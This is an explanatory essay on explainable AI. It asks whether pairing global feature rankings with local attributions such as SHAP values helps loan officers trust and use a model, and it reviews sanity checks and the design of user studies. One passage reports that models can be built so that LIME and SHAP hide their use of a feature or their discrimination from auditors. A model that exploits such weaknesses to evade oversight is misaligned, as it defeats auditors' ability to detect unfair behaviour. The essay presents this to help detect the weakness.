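# Do global and local explanations together improve trust in AI and work with it?

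## Global and local explanations, and why they are paired

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that produces readable accounts of how models arrive at their outputs. For example, a bank's loan officer might use a model that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay, and advises refusal below 50. One applicant scores 41. The left side of the officer's screen ranks the factors that affect the model's scores in general, with income first, followed by existing debt, missed payments and length of credit history. The right side shows the reasons for this one refusal. Compared with the average applicant, who scores 60, this applicant lost 15 points for two missed payments, 9 for a short credit history and 2 for existing debt, but gained 7 for a good income.

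The ranking is a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves across all or many inputs. Other global explanations include decision rules and simpler models that approximate the complex one, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). The list of reasons is a local explanation, which describes why a model gave one particular output. A display that gives the user both kinds of explanation for the same model is a paired explanation.

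The plus and minus figures on the right are feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature moved the output up or down. A feature is one item of the input, such as income. Methods calculate these scores differently. The widely used SHAP values average a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features.

Some inputs, such as images, are not lists of named items. Suppose the bank also runs an image model on a photograph of the house that secures the loan, and the model rates the house as in poor repair. A local explanation of that rating may be a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions of the image that most affected the output, perhaps a patch of roof. Identifying the exact part of an input that an output depended on is called localisation. It also matters for text. An officer with a forty-page bank statement needs to know which line affected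 the output, and gains little from learning that the statement as a whole did. These explanations are useful only if they have faithfulness, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model computes. A saliency map might highlight a damaged roof, which would be a sensible reason for a poor rating, even though the model reacted to the grey sky behind it.

### Where the distinction comes from

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) already contrasted a "local explanation" with the "global view". The usual methods of the time, such as feature selection, gave one explanation for the whole training set. They wanted an explanation for each data point and defined it as a gradient. If p(x) is the model's probability that an input x belongs to the positive class, the explanation of a case x₀ is ∇p(x) at x = x₀. This gradient is a list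 with one number per feature. The sign of each number indicates whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size indicates by how much.

They also argued that the global view is not enough because opposite local effects can cancel out in it. In one of their examples, a model separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. Each explanation is clear on its own, but someone who averages the two, signs included, may conclude that petal size hardly matters.

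Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early connection between trust and the distinction between local and global explanations in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They argued that explaining one prediction helps with the first but is "not sufficient" for judging the model as a whole. To help users judge the model, they proposed showing them several explained cases, chosen to cover the most important features across the data without repeating one another. They tested the idea with people who had to choose between classifiers, fix a bad one or say what was wrong with it. They also noted that a feature can be important globally but unimportant in a given case, and vice versa, which is the basis of the argument for pairing the two kinds of explanation.

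### The case for showing both

An officer who sees only the local explanation on the right-hand side of the screen will probably generalise from it. If she reads that two missed payments lowered this applicant's score by 15 points, she will expect about the same drop for the next applicant, although in a model with interactions a long credit history might reduce it. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, argue that people ordinarily use local explanations to learn something general from single cases, for instance whether the model depends on a spurious correlation or on a protected characteristic such as race. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, report that users do over-generalise in this way.

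Zhou and colleagues show how badly readers can go wrong when they generalise from the explanation of one sentence to the whole model. Their example is a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" has −0.02. Nothing is wrong with this explanation, but a reader who inferred from it that the model gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores function words would often be wrong. The rule that every word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1 holds for only 3.1 per cent of the words it applies to. The inference about function words is more reliable but still unsafe, since only 64 per cent of them have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05.

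With only the left-hand side, the officer has the opposite difficulty. The applicant asks why the bank refused, and income is at the top of the ranking, but it counted in this applicant's favour. The two sides of the screen can both be right. Suppose that one applicant in ten has missed payments and loses 15 points for it, while the other nine each gain a point or two for a clean record. Missed payments then move scores up or down by about three points on average. If income moves nearly every score by about seven points, it ranks well above missed payments in general but still has little to do with this refusal.

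The officer can also compare the two explanations. If a refusal depends heavily on a factor that ranks near the bottom in general, she knows that the case is unusual for the model and can go back to the file. If postcode is among the reasons, the ranking helps her judge whether the model relied on it just in this case or does so routinely, which would be a matter for the bank's compliance department.

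It is less clear whether this requires a separate global display. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), local and global explanations do not conflict, and aggregating local ones can bring a user closer to a global understanding. Users may do this aggregating themselves. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) points out that people can come to understand a system by working with it over time and seeing many instances. An officer who handles fifty files a week will form some general picture of the model with or without a ranking, but it will be based on the files she happened to receive and dominated by the few she remembers best. Ribeiro and colleagues select the cases for the user because users have limited time and patience to examine them.

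Another objection is that global and local explanations serve different people. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classes bankers as "operators", people who use a model's outputs to support decisions. It matches operators and the subjects of decisions with local explanations, and assigns global ones mainly to developers and to validators such as auditors. On this view, the officer needs the local explanation and the auditor needs the global one. The case for pairing depends on rejecting this division, at least in part. An officer who can overrule the model makes a small judgement about it each time she decides whether to do so, and for that she needs some idea of how it behaves in cases other than the one in front of her.

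### The case against

A second explanation takes time to read, which leaves an officer with ten minutes per file less time for the file itself. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no user can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds of features contribute to it, even if the user can inspect every weight. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, describes the design problem as a balance between transparency and cognitive load, the mental effort of taking in the material. Pairing explanations adds to this load because the user must read both and work out how they fit together.

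The two explanations may seem to conflict. Income ranks first on the left of the officer's screen and missed payments rank first on the right, so someone who has not done the arithmetic could reasonably conclude that one side is wrong. Sometimes one is. Many global explanations are simpler models that imitate the original and also produce an explanation for each case, but according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), these derived explanations might not always be accurate. Local explanations can, as Sunny notes, differ for nearly identical inputs. From the screen alone, the officer cannot tell whether the two sides differ harmlessly in scope or one of the methods has made an error.

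A short global description also generally involves a trade-off between how often it holds and how specific it is, which Zhou and colleagues call validity and sharpness. Their rule about positive words holds about 90 per cent of the time if the range of attributions is widened to between −0.01 and 1. But roughly 71 per cent of all attributions in the data, for words of any kind, fall in that range, so the widened rule barely distinguishes positive words from others. A ranking of four items on a bank's screen involves the same trade-off, and its designer has usually settled it without telling the user.

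Adding a second, true explanation may also fail to correct a misreading of the first. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes "leaky explanations", simplifications that hide details readers need to interpret them correctly. In one of its examples, a user sees that a feature counted against an outcome and infers that raising the feature would improve it. The attribution does not support that inference, because it describes the feature's contribution to one output, not what would happen if the feature changed. If the officer has already made this mistake, a global ranking does not correct it, because the ranking addresses a different question. She needs to be told what the attribution cannot show, and she could also overlook the ranking's own limits.

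The most serious worry, to my mind a designer's rather than a user's, is persuasion.

People can find a fuller display convincing without learning anything from it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) takes up an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg, who distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation seems to the user. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful leads people to misunderstand the system and trust it without good reason. Two panels that agree can make this worse, because agreement looks like corroboration. If the same method produced both panels from the same model, they share the method's errors, and the second adds little independent evidence.

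### Trust, fault-finding and joint decisions

Designers who show both global and local explanations hope that people will trust the system more appropriately, find its faults faster and make better decisions with its help. Researchers measure these outcomes separately. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 papers with user studies by what they measured, and puts trust, the detection of undesired behaviour and the joint performance of human and AI under different headings.

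Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether a person follows the system's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the same distinction between an attitude under uncertainty and a behavioural choice. In Lee and See's account of trust in automation, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises, trust guides reliance. However, trust does not determine reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as a bank officer must if policy forbids her to overrule the model. Someone else may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever assessing its advice.

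Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Its counterpart, under-reliance, means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so it requires the person to tell the two apart. Suppose the model gives the right advice on 80 files out of 100, and every decision is a plain yes or no, so that an officer who rejects wrong advice thereby decides correctly. If she rejects *w* pieces of wrong advice and *r* pieces of right advice, the number of correct decisions is

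80 − *r* + *w*.

An officer who follows every recommendation gets 80 files right and over-relies on the model in the other 20. If a display makes her more sceptical of all its recommendations, she might reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 10 of the 80 right ones. Her over-reliance would halve, but she would still get 80 files right. She does better than the model only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Even if her trust in the model as a whole matched its accuracy of four in five, she would not know from that which 20 files to doubt.

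An explanation that reveals a fault in a model may rightly lower trust in it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. A model trained on such data can look accurate in testing and fail in use, but an explanation that lists the ID number among the reasons for a prediction exposes the problem. A doctor who sees this should trust the model less, so a study that measured success only by increased trust would count the explanation as a failure.

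Finding a fault also doesn't automatically improve decisions. A developer can remove the ID number and retrain the model, but the doctor or officer using the model has to work out in which cases the fault changed the advice and what the right answer would have been. Conversely, an officer may make a better decision without learning anything about the model's faults, because a local explanation led her to a line in the bank statement that she had missed.

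## How to build an explanation that has both parts

The designer of the loan officer's screen has to choose a method for the local part first, and then either derive the global part from it or make one separately. The next step is to check each part against the model and the two parts against each other, and the last is to lay out the screen. Mistakes in one step carry into later ones. For example, an error in the attributions on the right also distorts any ranking on the left that averages them.

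### Choosing the local method

Local methods measure different things. A gradient reflects only small changes in a feature, so it can mislead where the model's response has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. If x stood for income, the gradient for a well-paid applicant would make income seem unimportant, although it produced nearly all of her score. SHAP values compare the applicant with a reference, usually the average applicant, and divide the whole difference in score among the features.

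The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a game among the players who produced them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

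The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when we add feature i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features. The sum is therefore feature i's average contribution over all orderings.

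With two features, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a model uses only income and credit history, and an applicant scores 5 points below average. Given her income alone, the expected score is 1 point below average, and given her credit history alone, it is 2 points below. If income is added first, it contributes −1 and credit history then contributes −4. If credit history is added first, it contributes −2 and income then contributes −3. Averaging over the two orders gives −2 for income and −3 for credit history, which add up to the full −5.

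Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only additive feature contributions with three properties. The contributions must sum to the model's output (local accuracy), and a feature missing from the input must get a contribution of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its value must not fall (consistency). LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around one case. The same kind of regression produces SHAP values if the samples are weighted in one particular way. Lundberg and Lee showed that because LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, its attributions can violate local accuracy or consistency.

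The value of v(S) depends on what the designer puts in place of the features outside S, which the proof does not specify. Interventional SHAP, the more common version, replaces them with values from randomly chosen applicants, so the model may have to score a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are consistent with the known features. This avoids impossible applicants, but the necessary probabilities are hard to estimate, and a feature that the model ignores can receive a nonzero SHAP value because it is correlated with one that the model uses. That would be a serious defect for an officer who wants to know whether the model uses postcode. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but features in loan data rarely are.

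Computing time matters too, because a global part made from local ones needs a local explanation for every case. An exact calculation covers 2^d sets of features for d features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, estimates the values from a sample of the sets and works with any model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented an exact method for models made of decision trees that is fast enough for whole datasets. They calculated that getting precise estimates by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data alone.

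### Making the global part from the local ones

Suppose the two-feature model scores four applicants, and the applicant above is number 4.

| | Income | Credit history | Score relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Applicant 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Applicant 3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Applicant 4 | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Mean of absolute values | 2.0 | 1.5 | |
| Mean of signed values | 0 | 0 | |

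The usual global score for a feature is its mean absolute SHAP value, which ignores whether the feature raised or lowered each prediction. Income has the higher score, at 2.0 compared with 1.5 for credit history. For applicant 4, however, credit history accounts for three of the five lost points.

The signed means are both zero because opposite effects cancel out, as they did for petal size in the iris example. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from the average, w(x − E[x]), so the signed mean is always zero over the data used to compute that average. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the direction of the effect. The officer cannot tell from a bar of length 2.0 for income whether a high income raises or lowers the score.

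The figure of 1.5 also doesn't show that credit history usually helps a little and occasionally hurts a lot. A designer can show this by displaying the individual values next to their average. Lundberg and colleagues combined local explanations across whole datasets in this way. In health data on 14,407 people with 79 features, they found risk factors for death that were rare but had large effects. Such factors rank low when sorted by average effect.

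A low average can mislead even more. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, built a model that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. In their example, the data points form a ring when plotted on two features. Interventional SHAP mixes feature values from different points, so it also evaluates the model off the ring. They chose the model's outputs there to make the feature's SHAP value zero everywhere on the ring. Sarpong and Commey report that Slack and colleagues used the same weakness to hide a model's discrimination from both LIME and SHAP.

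As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table separately, then computing SHAP values on the shuffled rows and averaging them. They prove that a feature with a small average on these rows has little effect on the model's output. They built their counterexample on purpose, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. Shuffling also produces applicants who could not exist, and the resulting ranking partly describes them. The ranking is more useful to an auditor who asks whether the model uses a feature at all than to an officer who wants to know what usually counts among her own applicants.

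Local explanations can also be merged without averaging numbers. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX, a 2021 method that builds a global explanation by aggregating similar local ones in a hierarchy. Suppose the local explanation for one applicant is the rule "refuse if income is below £20,000 and there are at least two missed payments", and for another it is "refuse if income is below £22,000 and there are at least three". A merged rule might be "refuse if income is below £22,000 and there are at least two". This rule is short and keeps the direction of both effects, but it also applies to someone with an income of £21,000 and two missed payments. Neither original rule applied to that person, and the model may well accept them.

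A designer can avoid such invented cases by showing real ones. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes SP-LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure for choosing explained cases to represent a model. Each case shows which features occurred together and whether each one raised or lowered the score, but a handful of cases cannot show how common each pattern is. An officer who saw only applicants 1 and 2 would think that credit history always adds a point. If she saw only applicants 1 and 4, she would know that it can subtract three points, but she might think this happens half the time.

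Averages and rankings make little sense for raw images, because the same pixel may show roof in one photograph and sky in the next. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes one alternative, SpRAy, which clusters the saliency maps of many images so that a person can look for distinct patterns of behaviour. Concept-based methods instead describe an image model by what it recognises, such as tiles or cracks.

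### Making the global part separately

The designer can also set aside the local explanations and train a second, simpler model to imitate the first. For the bank, this might be a decision tree with six branches, which the officer can read as rules. According to the same taxonomy, rules extracted from a model usually only approximate it. If the tree gives the same advice as the original on 95 files out of 100, the other five may be the unusual ones where the officer most needs help. The tree may also give the same advice for different reasons. If applicants from one postcode tend to earn less, the tree could split on income where the original model used postcode, and an auditor reading the tree would miss the original's use of postcode.

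One response is to train the simple model so that it also fits the local explanations. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) does this with contrastive explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the output to change. According to the paper, the result is a proxy and may not fully reproduce the original model's reasoning. *GLEAMS* (2024) takes both parts from a single substitute model. It divides the space of possible inputs into rectangular cells and fits a linear model in each. The coefficients in an applicant's cell are her local explanation, and the method computes the global scores from the same coefficients. The two parts fit together well, but both describe the substitute, so they can share its errors.

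A designer can draw a partial dependence plot without a second model. To draw one for income, the designer sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's scores, then repeats this for £21,000 and so on. Unlike a feature ranking, the curve shows the direction and shape of income's effect, including any level above which more income stops helping.

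The curve's height at a given income equals v(S) in the interventional version of the SHAP formula when S contains only income. The plot therefore has the same problem with impossible combinations. It can also hide opposite effects by averaging them. If a larger loan lowers tenants' scores by 5 points and raises the scores of an equal number of homeowners by 5, the curve for loan size is flat, even though the model uses loan size for everyone.

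### Checking each part against the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of faithfulness. The researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and produces the explanation again. The weights hold everything the model learned, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot describe what it learned. Their example is the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, which serves as the explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so new weights necessarily change it. For a deep network, they randomised all the weights at once, layer by layer in a cascade, or one layer at a time with the others fixed. In a second test, the researcher shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model on them and compares its explanations with those of the original model.

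Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which draws a saliency map by passing a modified gradient back through the network. Its maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such a map can still look convincing, since even an edge detector would neatly trace the roof and windows of the house in the bank's photograph without using the model at all.

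To test both the global ranking and the local explanations for the two-feature loan model, the designer can shuffle the record of who repaid, retrain the model and recompute both. If income still leads the ranking by the same margin and applicant 4 still receives the same reasons, the display does not reflect what the model learned about repayment.

Passing a weight-randomisation check is weaker evidence about an explanation than failing one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the saliency maps of its image classifier changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a map can do so and still mark the wrong regions. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

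The result of a sanity check also depends on how the test is set up. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a test in which each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results vary with how the weights are randomised. It suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map could change because of noise alone.

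Designers can also test an explanation by removing the features with the highest attributions and checking whether the output changes as much as the attributions imply. However, removal may produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a telltale word to the training texts, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether it appears at the top of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures, because explanation methods that rank highest on one often rank lowest on another.

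*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) uses interventions to compare local and averaged SHAP values. Xie and Al-Moubayed worked with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and short film reviews. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, converted the model's internal activity into a list of 32,768 features, few of them active at once. Two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, learned to predict from these features whether a review was positive. They used SHAP to explain the probes' predictions. To measure a feature's real effect, they switched it off and recorded how much this shifted the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

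For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local values and the 20 with the largest averaged values. They then calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between each kind of score and the measured effects, once for the size of the effects and once for their direction. Many features with large averages are inactive in a given sentence, so switching them off does nothing. This gives local values an unfair advantage, because they already reflect which features are active. To control for this, they repeated the comparison with active features only.

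| Probe | Features compared | Property of the effect | Local SHAP | Averaged SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Size | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | Active only | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | All | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear | Active only | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | All | Size | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural network | Active only | Size | 0.077 | 0.371 |
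| Neural network | All | Direction | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Neural network | Active only | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Local values ranked the size of effects much better than averaged values did across all features. Among active features, that advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the neural network. Local values were still better at showing the direction of effects for both, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys directional information that local values contain.

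That conclusion needs some care because the local correlations for direction are only about 0.1, and most of the gap comes from averaged values that pointed the wrong way. The study also averaged signed SHAP values, not absolute ones. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activity in the test sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so much of this difference is chance, and averaging is almost certain to lose the direction, as with the zeros in the table of applicants. The study is therefore good evidence against averaging signed values, but it did not test the mean absolute ranking that a bank would probably display. The interventions also acted on the language model while SHAP explained the probes, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the model and the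 probes. The study covers only one small model and one task.

### Checking that the parts agree

The global and local explanations can rank different features first without contradicting each other, as they do for applicant 4. They would contradict each other if the global explanation included a rule that low income leads to refusal, but the local explanation showed that low income raised the score of an applicant the rule covers.

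Many apparent contradictions come from different points of comparison. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, when both equal 1. Compared with a reference where both are 0, each feature receives half the credit. Compared with a reference where only the first is 1, the second feature receives all of it. Both explanations are correct. The same thing happens on the bank's screen if the right side compares an applicant with all applicants but the designer built the left side from approved loans only. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if they share choices such as the reference and the treatment of missing features, so the designer should set these before comparing explanations.

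The global and local parts must also measure the same quantity. SAGE, a global method based on Shapley's formula, ranks features by how much they contribute to the model's accuracy. A feature can change the model's scores a great deal without making them more accurate, and it would then rank high by mean absolute SHAP and low by SAGE. An officer who saw a SAGE ranking beside SHAP attributions would need a label explaining the difference.

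Agreement between the two parts of an explanation is weak evidence that they are accurate, even when they come from different methods. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP with two gradient-based methods on the neural-network probe. The three importance rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured size of effects across all 116 features at only 0.20 to 0.28. A designer who only compared the methods with each other would have been much too confident in all three.

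### Displaying the two parts

The simplest layout is the bank's, which gives each part its own panel and leaves the officer to connect them. A single panel can show her how they connect. If the left side shows the range of past SHAP values for each feature, a dot can mark the current applicant's value within that range, so the officer sees at once that −3 for credit history is unusual.

Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, built such an interface for people without technical training. Loan requests appear as rows in a table, and the colour of each cell shows how far that feature raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Beside the table, box plots show how much each feature value contributed across earlier predictions. A narrow box means the value's contribution is consistent, and a wide one means it depends on other features. An orange circle marks any contribution far outside the usual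 range, as a warning not to generalise from that case. Short texts explain the charts when the user points at an element.

Chromik chose these texts because earlier research had found that even machine-learning experts misread SHAP charts. Showing the texts only on request keeps the screen uncluttered, but a user who never points at the warning circle won't read what it means. It takes experiments to find out whether people make better decisions when they have to ask for an explanation.

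Sixteen people recruited online explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes, then used the global view to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Eleven felt they understood at least which features were important, but six of the sixteen made larger errors than random guessing would on average. Some called the display overwhelming at first, and one asked for a summary of each request and of the global view. No comparison group saw only one part or only the charts, so the study cannot show what the pairing or the texts contributed. The loan requests were also mainly typical cases, for which a global view should be most useful.

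For language models, the designer has to decide what counts as a feature. Attributions for single words are slow to compute over a long text and break up phrases that carry meaning only together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group the words themselves. The tool applies KernelSHAP to the groups, removing them in different combinations and asking the language model for ten answers each time. It then plots how quickly the answer changes as it removes the highest-scoring groups, and derives a fidelity score from the curve. Even a paragraph-by-paragraph view is still a local explanation, because it concerns one input. The officer with the forty-page bank statement could begin with whole pages and divide only those that mattered.

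In one worked example, a model is asked whether a restaurant suits a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare and the customer does not eat raw meat, so the model correctly answers no. Attributions for whole sentences pointed to the right two sentences but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. After the user split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases received high attributions, and the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

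Boyle and colleagues asked ten people to make explanations with the tool, and four experts to compare them with explanations from two automatic methods. On average across the tasks, the experts chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64 per cent of the time, against 28 and 8 per cent for the automatic ones. The experts judged by inspection, and Boyle and colleagues did not test whether the explanations led to better predictions or decisions. The four novices of the ten makers rated the tool 6.3 out of 7 for helping them understand the model but 3.0 for ease of use, so a bank that let its officers regroup the text would have to train them first.

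## How to test whether both parts together beat either one

Suppose the bank has built its two-panel screen and wants to know whether officers need both panels. It has to assign officers at random to four groups, which see neither explanation, only the global one, only the local one, or both. If it compared only the full screen with the score alone, any improvement might have come entirely from one panel.

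### What four groups can show

Suppose each officer then predicts the model's advice on a set of new files, and the groups get these percentages right.

| | No local explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No global explanation | 60 | 70 |
| Global explanation | 64 | 70 |

Officers with both explanations scored ten points higher than those with neither and six points higher than those with only the global one, but no higher than those with only the local one. The first two comparisons alone could make pairing look useful, even though the bank could remove the global ranking and officers would do just as well. A test of pairing should therefore compare both parts with the better single part.

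Averaging across groups can hide which officers benefit from the ranking. Officers who saw the ranking averaged 67, and those who did not averaged 65. An analyst comparing only these averages would conclude that the ranking helps, although the whole gain comes from officers who had no local explanation.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used the four-group design with 124 people and an AI agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each move, one saw both, and one saw neither. Maps and bars both explain single moves, so the study did not test a global explanation, but the same design can be used to test global and local explanations together. People who saw both gave better descriptions of how the agent worked than people who saw neither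 (p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about 1 in 200 studies.

Anderson and colleagues recognised that one part might account for this. They compared everyone who saw the bars with everyone who did not, and did the same for the maps. The bars had a clear advantage (p = 0.012) and the maps a weaker one (p = 0.086). But these are averages across groups, and the paper reports no test of both parts against the bars alone.

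Researchers may also want to know whether the two parts reinforce each other, which statisticians call an interaction. It equals

(both − local only) − (global only − neither).

In the table, the interaction is (70 − 70) − (64 − 60) = −4, because the ranking adds four points on its own and none when shown with the local explanation. If the group with both had scored 72, the interaction would still be negative, at −2, but the pair would beat the local explanation alone by two points and might be worth having. A positive interaction doesn't guarantee that the pair is useful. If the ranking alone misled officers and lowered their score to 54, and the group with both scored 69, the interaction would be +5, but the local explanation alone would still be the best display.

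### What a missing group costs

Without the "neither" group, a study can show which explanation works best but not whether any of them helps. Rong and colleagues point out that a comparison of explanation methods always produces a winner. If officers who saw only the score had predicted 75 per cent of the advice correctly, every display in the table would have lowered their accuracy.

A very weak comparison is little better than none. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their claims on people. Many of them only asked whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

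*Best of both worlds* (2021) shows why a study needs a separate group for each kind of explanation alone. Its 78 participants predicted the labels an image model would assign. One group saw no explanation, one saw global explanations and one saw both global and local explanations. Adding local explanations to global ones significantly improved the predictions. But no group saw only local explanations, so the global ones may have contributed nothing to the performance of the group that saw both.

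Other studies have no group that sees only global or only local explanations. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), all 20 participants worked with two global explanations and one local one, either in sequence or together. The study compares two ways of presenting the same explanations, which is useful to a designer who has already decided to show all of them.

The researcher also has to decide what the "neither" group sees. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave this group randomly sampled clips of an agent at work. The group with the global explanation saw clips from decisive moments instead. The difference between the two groups therefore measures the benefit of choosing the clips well. Someone who saw no clips would presumably have done worse than either group.

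Having every officer try all four screens would let the bank recruit fewer officers and would remove differences between people from the comparison. But an officer who studied the ranking on Monday still remembers it on Tuesday, when she is supposed to have only the local explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used both this design and separate groups, and explains that separate groups avoid learning effects but give more variable results because they contain different people.

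### Outcome measures

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest that a minimal trust scale could ask whether the user trusts the machine's outputs and would follow its advice. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), a study of local and global explanations, used a longer trust scale, designed with 11 items, and a satisfaction scale designed with eight. The other measures in the table record what people do.

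| Outcome | Example item or formula | Effect of a persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "Do you trust the machine's outputs?" | Raises it directly |
| Satisfaction | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail." | Raises it directly |
| Predicting the model | Outputs predicted correctly ÷ outputs predicted | Little, since the model's output settles the answer |
| Final accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ all decisions | Can raise it if the AI is more accurate than the user |
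| Over-reliance | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | Makes it worse |
| Faults found | Planted faults identified ÷ planted faults | Probably lowers it |
| Time taken | Minutes per decision | Can shorten it by discouraging checks |

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether their satisfaction scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers gave the good ones an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. The test did not include a fluent explanation that misdescribes the model, which is harder to spot. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Rong and colleagues found that what people report often correlates only weakly with what they do, and recommend measuring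 both.

Asking officers to predict the model's output is a better test of understanding, but the explanations must not reveal the answer. Officers could add the attributions on the bank's screen to the average score and get the model's exact score without understanding the model. They should therefore study the explanations on one set of files and make their predictions on another, with the explanations hidden.

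Tests of fault-finding need a similar precaution. An officer who reports every feature as suspicious will find all the planted faults, so the researcher should also count false alarms.

Showing both explanations together can also slow people down by more than the sum of their separate delays. Anderson and colleagues measured how much time the maps and the bars each added when shown alone. At every decision point, showing both added more time than those two amounts combined. People who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

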